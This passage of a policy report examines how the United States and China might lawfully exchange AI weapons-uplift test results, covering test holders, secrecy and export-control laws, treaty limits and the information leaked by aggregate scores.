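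Secrecy can also hide honest mistakes, in evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. Few laboratories could check the original claims about one toxin because a journal had withheld its genetic sequence. Ho and Berg thought the published tests did not strongly show that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out.

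Three things have changed since their review appeared in June 2025:

- Ho and Berg wanted trials in real laboratories, and Active Site has now run a large one. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, between its estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. It considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.
- Comparing companies has become easier. Ho and Berg knew of no published biological evaluations by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI. A month later, Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for models from the first three. In June 2026 SecureBio introduced a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models, with scores for both abilities and safeguards.
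- Benchmarks have become less informative. METR argues that they can no longer rule out danger on their own now that models beat experts on most of them, and it suggests running human trials about every six months. Ellison and colleagues did find that a set of difficult questions can still tell models apart.

None of these changes lets outsiders check a company's private tests.

The drawbacks of secrecy are a good reason to show a test to more people, but not necessarily to a rival. Independent specialists at home or in an allied country could look for mistakes with less risk. They might also be more helpful, since a rival that found a gap in the test could keep quiet and exploit it. But a rival may not trust specialists the other state has chosen, so their approval would not settle whether that state was keeping its promise.

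### Disagreement among biosecurity experts

80,000 Hours asked 11 biosecurity experts how they handle information hazards, and promised them anonymity so they could speak freely. Four wanted more openness, two urged caution, and the other five were in between.

The experts who favored openness mostly worried about bad decisions. One had struggled even to define the problem they were working on because colleagues would not describe it. Another suspected that biosecurity specialists' threat models contained severe mistakes that nobody could correct without seeing the models, and said that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in the field. A third thought that exaggerated stories inspire attackers more than the facts do, since the facts include years of work, high costs and a good chance of getting caught.

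The cautious experts worried about giving people ideas. One pointed out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. The other was irritated by colleagues who find an alarming paper and then publish an explanation of how to misuse it. But the same expert added that information is more often diplomatically sensitive than directly dangerous. Governments avoid accusing other governments of having biological weapons because they want to keep working with those governments.

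Several of the remaining experts said that the decision should depend on the audience. One asks whether sharing is necessary to inspire action, whether the recipient has the power to act and whether they can be discreet. A rival government would clearly have the power to act, since it could order its own companies to tighten their safeguards, but its discretion would be much harder to judge.

The interviews do not show what biosecurity experts in general believe, because 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established. The experts also discussed sharing information with colleagues, officials and the public. They did not discuss giving test material to a rival state, which someone who wants more openness among researchers might still oppose.

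### Which records are safe to share

The sceptics are right about only some parts of a test. Most test records can take either a fairly harmless form or a hazardous one.

| Record | Where the sceptics are persuasive | Where they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The broad stages of an attack | A detailed, ordered list of tasks |
| Items | Questions from open benchmarks | Private questions about obstacles that still stop attackers |
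| Answer key and rubric | Answers to open benchmarks, and the range of possible scores | Specialists' explanations, and rubrics that show which steps matter most |
| Model outputs | Refusals and trivial answers | Plans that experts have graded |
| Elicitation method | How long testers spent, and whether safeguards were on | Techniques that would improve a rival's models or defeat safeguards |
| Item scores | Results on open benchmarks | Results on private questions, if the rival can see the questions |
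| Total score | Models that anyone can download | Unreleased models |
| Verdict | Released models | Unreleased models |

The table includes entries for unreleased models because of what they reveal about a state's AI, which the sceptics' arguments do not address. A state could disclose most of the middle column at little risk, which would meet many of Ho and Berg's complaints. But a rival would not learn from this how the state's best models perform on the difficult private questions, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

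## Who designs and keeps sensitive test material

Many organizations hold the most sensitive tests and results. In the United States, they include AI companies, specialist contractors, a small civilian testing center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute also holds results on American models. China has several testing organizations, but much less is publicly known about what they keep secret.

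| Holder | What it holds | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, elicitation methods, in-house results | Classified questions and threat models |
| Contractors such as SecureBio | The questions, answer keys and rubrics they wrote | The models' weights, governments' threat models |
| CAISI and its TRAINS Taskforce | Results on several companies' models, some of them unreleased | Much of the developers' own test material |
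| NSA | Classified cyber benchmarks | Questions about other kinds of weapon |
| US nuclear weapons agency and laboratories | Secret nuclear knowledge and the questions based on it | The company's training methods, users' conversations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber ranges it built, results on American and Chinese models | Classified American questions |

### Developers, contractors and the British institute

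Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of its tests in-house and gave outside evaluators versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A developer can therefore announce a conclusion without any government's help. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

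Contractors know the questions and answers they wrote, and those who work for several developers may have files on tests of competing models. Outsiders cannot always tell who contributed to a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later the company added a note that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had contributed to its version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

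The British institute shares some of its knowledge with contractors too, since it built its hardest cyber range with SpecterOps. It also depends on developers for models without safeguards. But it now seems freer than its American counterpart to decide what to publish. Its results on OpenAI's newest models appeared months after CAISI had stopped publishing. American secrecy about a model is of limited use if an ally has tested the same model and publishes the results.

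### CAISI and the May 2026 agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that CAISI announced on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release, and they support testing in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

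By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. CAISI can therefore compare unreleased models from competing companies, which the companies cannot do themselves. The announcement did not give the number of evaluations that concerned weapons or used classified material. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which brings together national security experts from several agencies.

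In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

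Control of the center is also shifting. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more influence and money. A rival state might put less trust in results from a center that answers to the president's staff.

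### The secret testing framework

The government has placed much of its cyber testing outside CAISI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn exactly how its own model performed.

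The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several agencies take part in the review. To protect the companies' secrets from government staff, only a limited number of employees can use the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

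The White House gave details of the framework only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that even American allies did not know those details. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, as explained in its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

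The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had refused to release the documents despite reaching an agreement with the group in September. In a letter dated 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, which totaled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them. One was the seven-page framework, and 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and would reveal confidential business information.

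These records mostly concern the rules and the participants, so the refusal shows that the secrecy extends beyond test questions to information a rival would need before it could trust a verdict.

### A nuclear test from design to result

The best-documented example of need-to-know in AI testing is the work of Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2025 Anthropic published an account of what followed:

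1. **Design.** Government specialists supplied the nuclear knowledge behind the test. Anthropic considered the risk hard for a company to assess alone because so much of the relevant information is sensitive.
2. **Questioning.** NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
3. **Translation.** The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of "risk indicators", signs that a conversation is about nuclear weapons and not about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
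4. **Building.** Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.
5. **Checking.** Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. It generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples instead, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process.
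6. **Result.** In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA needed the other's most sensitive records to do its part. The NNSA did not have to tell Anthropic why each indicator mattered, only which conversations to flag. It saw artificial examples instead of the real Claude conversations that Anthropic could see. The public cannot tell whether any Claude model gave useful help with a nuclear weapon, because Anthropic's account does not reveal what the red team found and the published scores describe a filter rather than measure uplift.

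Even those scores are less precise than they look. Together they imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it used exactly 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could plausibly flag none of them. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, but a second system that reviewed flagged conversations together recognized them as harmless.

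Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. But less than a year after the account appeared, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. If it stopped, Anthropic could keep using its classifier but would have lost access to the specialists who could test newer models against secret knowledge.

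### Chinese testing institutions

In China, the people who write the standards and the people who run the tests overlap. TC260, the country's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group on the subject, called WG9, in March 2026. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from:

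- CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

At the group's first meeting, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize one another's evaluation results. That could let a state keep its test questions secret, but the other state would have to trust its testers. TC260's priorities for 2026 include grading the security of AI applications, agent safety and safeguards, but do not specifically mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

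Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant Chinese tests, including the biological and chemical scores for 18 models released in 2025. It also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a test of cyberattack skills. None of the seven models they tested in 2025 could get past real defenses such as a web application firewall, though models have improved greatly since.

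CAICT is the most prominent state-backed tester. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, as AI Safety in China reported. It rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk. In one group of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks in its accompanying report, although its president had previously stressed their importance. It explained that Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious use.

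CAICT widened its benchmark in February 2026 to include misuse in "dangerous domains", but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. It has also tended to publish results without naming the models, so a foreign government can learn how Chinese models perform in general, but not which company has a problem.

It is not publicly known whether China tests AI models against classified weapons knowledge, which body would do so, or whether Chinese companies hand over unreleased models and versions without safeguards. The police institute and the security evaluation center are plausible places for secret cyber tests, but belonging to a standards group is not evidence that they run any. China has published no tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge, but it may still run them. The NNSA's tests became public because Anthropic told a reporter about them.

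### Putting a complete result together

If the United States agreed to show China the complete record of one nuclear uplift test, the NNSA would have to supply the questions and the knowledge needed to grade the answers. The AI company would have to explain which version of the model it had provided and how it had prepared it. Under need-to-know rules, perhaps nobody has ever had a reason to see all of this together. Officials might have to create a complete file for the exchange, and that file would be more dangerous than any of the separate records.

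Keeping the records apart makes a leak of the complete file less likely. If each holder has a 5% chance of a leak each year, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that two independent holders both leak within ten years is 16%, compared with 40% for a single holder with the complete file. But one leaked record could do enough harm by itself, especially if it was the set of questions.

The officials who negotiate the exchange may not be allowed to read the file either. The Treasury helped design the cyber testing framework, and its secretary has spoken publicly about plans for the AI dialogue with China, but its officials have no obvious need to know the NNSA's questions. Without reading them, a negotiator cannot judge whether a proposed sample gives away too much or whether the sample China offers in return is a serious test.

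The negotiators could ask cleared specialists for advice, but the specialists might not be free to explain why they recommend accepting or refusing an offer. The specialists would have reason to be cautious, since they would probably get more blame for a leak than for a failed negotiation. American negotiators also would not know which Chinese body, if any, holds comparable material.

The NNSA's list of risk indicators suggests a way around some of this. Specialists who knew the secrets wrote a less sensitive version for people who could use it, and they could write another for negotiators. A version for the Chinese government would have to leave out much more. Anthropic could accept the NNSA's list without knowing the reasons behind it because both wanted the classifier to work. China, however, would have to consider whether American specialists had left something out to protect a secret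 or to hide a failure.

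## Secrecy and export-control laws

Even if two governments agreed on which test records to exchange, the people who handed over the records might be committing a crime. Most of the relevant laws were written before AI tests existed, and each covers different parts of a test.

### American nuclear secrets

The strictest American rules concern nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it. The reference article *Restricted Data* explains that nuclear information is therefore often called "born classified", even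 if it was created outside the government.

A company physicist who worked out a good test question about weapon design might therefore have created a secret without seeing a classified document. A model's answer could raise the same problem. The courts have never settled how far the principle goes. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order stopping the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

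Grading a model's answers can also disclose a secret. If a public model describes part of a weapon, a reader cannot tell whether the description is right until a government specialist confirms the secret by marking it correct. For much the same reason, the Energy Department tells staff with clearances not to comment on classified information that appears in public. The answer key to a serious test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge is therefore likely to be Restricted Data, and individual scores could be too.

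The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* bars the government from exchanging Restricted Data with other countries except under a few listed forms of cooperation. Sharing other nuclear information does not require a cooperation agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), though export rules may still apply.

### Classification by executive order

Biological, chemical and cyber information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows this if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

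A biological test that a contractor writes for an AI company would normally fall outside this system, but the same questions written for a government agency could be secret. Similarly, a company could publish its own test result, but an official who leaked the government's identical result for the same model might go to prison.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals a further connection between them. This rule could cover a threat model built entirely from published facts.

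A separate National Disclosure Policy governs which classified military information officials may show to foreign governments. The recipient must be willing and able to protect the information, and the United States must gain something at least as valuable in return. An arms agreement might meet the second condition, but few American officials would agree that China meets the first. Officials can make exceptions to the policy, but it does not cover Restricted Data.

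### Export rules for unclassified tests

Unclassified material can still fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The regulations cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Controlled items include many pathogens and toxins, some laboratory equipment and certain tools for breaking into computers. A company generally needs a license to send technology for producing a listed pathogen to China.

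The regulations also apply inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a Chinese scientist on a work visa reads a controlled answer key at a company in Boston, the company has exported it to China. A joint American and Chinese testing team would face this problem every day.

Export controls exempt unclassified information as "published" if anyone can obtain it and pass it on. A benchmark available only to vetted users would not qualify. Perversely, a company might be free to post a biology question online, where terrorists could read it, but need a license to give the same question to a Chinese official who had promised to protect it.

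The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations are stricter. They cover technical data about items on a list of weapons, including some biological and chemical agents, but exclude general science and material in the public domain. The department's policy is to deny licenses for China. A question about growing a dangerous bacterium might fall under the Commerce rules, while one about adapting it as a weapon would probably fall under the State Department's.

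### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export rules to restrict access to AI models themselves. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

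Kim (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the department feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Someone had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

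The order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A BIS official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

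On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

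- **The weights.** These fit the export rules best, but ordinary users never receive them.
- **The outputs.** An answer might count as technology if someone needed it to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the model.** This is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it.

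Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also gives reasons to doubt the third theory. In 2016 BIS explained that having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The deemed-export rule also exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. That exemption weakens a reply Commerce might make, that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

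The dispute matters for testing because Chinese evaluators might want to question an American model over the internet. If access itself counts as an export, the government could block them with one letter, even if their questions were harmless. If only some outputs count as exports, the developer could run the evaluators' questions itself and send them the total score without the model's answers.

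### Chinese and British law

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defense, diplomacy, science and technology, and other subjects. Officials have to designate information as secret, as they do for most American secrets. But the revised law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause some harm if leaked. A government tester's unpublished results might qualify. The law also requires organizations to protect data that become a state secret when combined, much like the American rule on collections.

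Three other Chinese laws could cover a test that nobody has declared secret:

- **The Data Security Law (2021)** requires stronger protection for "important data", which generally need a government security assessment before they leave the country. It also forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. The ban might not apply to CAISSI, which is not a law enforcement agency, but CAISSI shares a department with BIS, which enforces American export rules.
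- **The Export Control Law (2020)** covers technologies and related data, including transfers to foreigners inside China. Exporters also need a license for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.
- **The Biosecurity Law (2021)** bans helping anyone to acquire biological weapons and lets officials list technologies that could contribute to them.

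A Chinese laboratory may find it hard to tell in advance whether a set of questions is "important data", so its staff would probably ask permission before sharing anything new. But if China's leadership wanted an exchange, it could approve one through existing government departments.

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures without lawful authority. It applies to staff at the AI Security Institute, who are civil servants. It also protects information that other governments have supplied in confidence, which could include American test material. The National Security Act 2023 adds penalties of up to life imprisonment for disclosing protected information to help a foreign power against Britain's interests. Ministers could authorize an official exchange, but they would risk a serious dispute if they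 passed on American secrets without permission.

### Treaty duties not to help weapons programs

Three treaties limit what a government may share even if its own laws allow it:

| Treaty | Whom states must not help | Forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state, group of states or international organization | Making or acquiring biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anyone | Any activity the treaty bans |
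| Non-Proliferation Treaty (duty of nuclear-weapon states) | Any state without recognized nuclear-weapon status | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not prevent the United States from sharing the results of an AI nuclear-uplift test with China, because it recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states. Sharing them with most other countries could violate the treaty. No comparable treaty covers cyber weapons.

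All three treaties forbid assistance "in any way", which is broad enough to cover information. But a state that shared a test to verify an agreement could argue that it was trying to prevent weapons development. International law generally treats a state as responsible for helping another state's violation only if it knew the circumstances. The Biological Weapons Convention also encourages states to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes.

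This defense would be convincing if the state had shared only a total score, but much weaker if it had shared a graded attack plan. It would also be weaker if the state already suspected the recipient of having a weapons program. The United States would struggle to claim ignorance about China, because American compliance reports have repeatedly raised concerns about Chinese military research with possible biological weapons uses.

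UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires countries to maintain controls that keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from terrorists and other non-state groups. If a government shared test material without insisting on safeguards and the material leaked, the government might also be accused of neglecting that duty.

### Lawful ways to share

The simplest option is to declassify a record, but this generally makes it available to everyone. That may be acceptable for a total score, but not for a dangerous test question. Restricted Data is also harder to declassify than other secrets. The Energy and Defense Departments must agree to release information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and if they cannot agree, the president decides.

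For unclassified technology, the Commerce Department can issue a license for a particular recipient and attach conditions. A license would let a company share a question with a Chinese testing body without publishing it. But it would not bind the Chinese government as an agreement between states could, and Commerce probably could not enforce the conditions in China.

The United States needs a formal "agreement for cooperation" to share Restricted Data with another country. Most of the provisions that allow it to share nuclear weapons information apply only to countries that contribute to U.S. defense, which excludes China. However, a provision of the U.S. Code that Congress added in 1994 lets the president authorize the Energy Department to share Restricted Data necessary for "the verification of a treaty". The president must first determine that sharing would promote both countries' security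 without creating an unreasonable risk, and the recipient must guarantee that it will protect the data.

This provision could cover a nuclear uplift test, but the current US-China dialogue on AI is not a treaty, and a joint statement by the two presidents probably would not be one either. The other purposes listed in the provision concern nuclear materials, the control of atomic weapons and classification standards, so they fit AI testing poorly. The two countries might therefore need a treaty on AI before the United States could share the secret evidence that would persuade China to sign it.

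### The attempt to exchange warhead data with Russia

The 1994 provision was part of an American effort to exchange nuclear secrets with Russia, a former enemy. After the Cold War, the two countries wanted to show each other that they were dismantling warheads and would not reuse the material. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a working group in January 1994. In September they agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and weapons-usable material, according to Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*.

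U.S. law allowed the government to share nuclear weapons secrets only for mutual defense, which prevented an exchange with Russia until Congress changed the law on 5 October 1994. The two countries still had to negotiate an agreement to protect whatever they exchanged. In December they concluded a narrower agreement on warhead safety and security, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994).

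In May 1995 Clinton and Yeltsin promised to exchange stockpile data regularly, let each other monitor stored material from dismantled weapons, and finish the broader legal agreement as soon as possible. Under their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995, in the Public Papers of the Presidents), neither side would hand over any information until the arrangements took effect.

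Russia broke off the talks late that year, and the two sides never resumed them. American officials suspected that recent personnel changes in the Russian government were partly responsible, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords*. Hafemeister passes on three broader explanations from the nuclear policy expert Matthew Bunn: Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as reluctant to open their own facilities, and the United States never offered Russia enough in return. Other American experts thought the plan was too ambitious.

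The failure suggests that changing the law is not enough. Congress had given the president the necessary power, and both presidents publicly supported the exchange, but officials on both sides did not want to reveal their secrets. The proposed data were less hazardous than many AI test records, since nobody can learn how to build a warhead from a count of warheads.

The United States and Russia cooperated successfully on less sensitive work. One agreement on securing nuclear material in Russia, reproduced in the National Academies' *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), explicitly barred them from exchanging classified information. American and Russian laboratories also developed ways to measure classified objects without revealing secret data. Hafemeister suggests that such measurements might not need an agreement for cooperation.

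### A score, a question and an answer

Suppose an American company and a Chinese laboratory have each written a private, unclassified biology test that covers a practical problem in producing a pathogen on both countries' control lists. Each organization wants to send the other a total score, a question with its correct answer, and a model's response to that question.

The American company could probably send its total score without a license, because nobody can use the number to produce a pathogen. It could also publish the score first to avoid any doubt. If a government agency had run the test, officials might have classified the result, and the agency would then need permission to disclose it. The Chinese laboratory could probably send its score too, because Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published similar results. But if a government tester scored an unreleased model, the score might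 be a state secret or a work secret.

The American company might well need a Commerce license to share the answer, which could be technology required to produce a controlled item. It would be less likely to need one for the question alone, unless the question revealed the solution. If the answer concerned the pathogen's use as a weapon, the State Department's rules would probably apply and the company should expect a refusal. The Chinese laboratory might also need an export license, and a security assessment if officials considered the material "important data". Either government could refuse permission if it suspected the recipient of having a weapons program.

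Sharing a model's response would raise few legal problems in either country if the model had refused or given a useless answer. A correct and detailed answer would raise much the same problems as the answer key, because export rules depend on what information contains and not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The American company could argue that anyone can already get the same response from a public model, but the exemption for published information was not written with AI in mind. The argument would be even weaker if testers had removed the model's safeguards, since the public could not obtain the same response. The Chinese laboratory could make a similar argument about a model that anyone can download, but it would still have to convince officials that the response was not controlled.

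## Reporting only aggregate results

Under aggregate-only reporting, a state would disclose total scores, risk levels or pass/fail verdicts from its weapons-uplift tests and withhold the tests and the individual answers. Total scores are among the easiest test records for American and Chinese organizations to exchange lawfully. Withholding the tests and answers protects most of the weapons knowledge in a test, but repeated totals can reveal individual results, and a total alone may be nearly useless to the state that receives it.

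### From a verdict to a score for each question

Testers can report a result in more or less detail. The table shows five options for an invented test of 200 questions, 20 in each of ten domains. It lists the maximum information each option can reveal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. This maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different reports the testers could have sent.

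| Report | Example | Possible reports | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Pass" | 2 | 1 bit |
| Risk level | "Medium", on a four-level scale | 4 | 2 bits |
| Total score | 62 out of 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| Score by domain | 11 out of 20 in the first domain, 4 in the second, and so on | About 17 trillion | 43.9 bits |
| Score by question | Right or wrong for each question | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

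Scores for each question are not aggregate results, but they mark the most detailed end of the scale. A report conveys less than the maximum amount of information if the rival can partly predict it. If the rival is already 95% sure that a model will pass, a pass/fail verdict conveys only about 0.3 bits on average.

The number of bits disclosed doesn't measure how much harm they could do. A rival that had never seen the questions could receive all 200 marks and learn almost nothing about weapons. A single bit would be far more dangerous if it confirmed that a particular route to a weapon works, because the rival's scientists could then stop working on the alternatives.

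The harm also depends on what the rival knows from other sources. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork imagines a database that gives the average heights of different groups. Anyone who has heard that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Turing's height, even if Turing is not in it. If an official boasted that an unreleased model had answered 40 more questions than its predecessor, a rival that knew the predecessor's total could work out the new model's score. Earlier published scores also offered clues about which American models were included in the average in the Kimi K3 assessment.

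### What existing guidelines would release

The Frontier Model Forum issued its guideline on biological tests in March 2025, based on the preliminary views of its member companies. It sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, an outline of the methods, who took part, which models the testers used, example tasks, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
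| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, an account of the elicitation |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer and some government agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model, details of its training data, private test sets |

Verdicts, risk levels and total scores normally belong in the first tier. But the guideline lists 18 kinds of information, and the right tier for eight of them depends on the result. Even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a new biological threat. The companies did not have rival states in mind, and few governments would count a rival as part of a trusted network. If a rival could see only the first tier, an official exchange would give it little more than a good public report would.

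Some experts cited in the guideline want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that these results are less hazardous because the testers looked for the ability and did not find it, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. This is a good reason to release more of the model's answers, but a weaker reason to release the questions, which contain the same weapons knowledge whether or not the model can answer them.

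The argument also applies to fewer models than it did in 2025. Anthropic can't claim inability for Mythos 5.1, for example, so it has to show that the model's safeguards work. The most convincing evidence would include the attacks testers tried, and the guideline puts successful attacks in the third tier.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison scores, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The points measure how well a developer has described its test, so a bad test could get full marks if the developer described it honestly.

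Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement about them appears in the report. The developer can also black out the hazardous parts of an example question if readers can still see how complex the task is. A third party that China would trust is harder to find. Even SecureBio, a private evaluator that has published its own reports on some models it tested before release, is an American organization.

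Developers have found some of STREAM's criteria hard to meet even when rivals are not a concern. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three detailed reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

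### How two totals can reveal one answer

Suppose a state reports that its model answered 62 of 200 questions correctly, then removes one faulty question and reports 61 of 199. The rival can now tell that the model answered the removed question correctly. If the new score had been 62 of 199, the rival would know that the model got it wrong.

Dwork illustrates differencing with a medical database that answers questions only about large groups. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and the difference reveals whether X does. Encrypting the database would not help, because it is supposed to give both answers.

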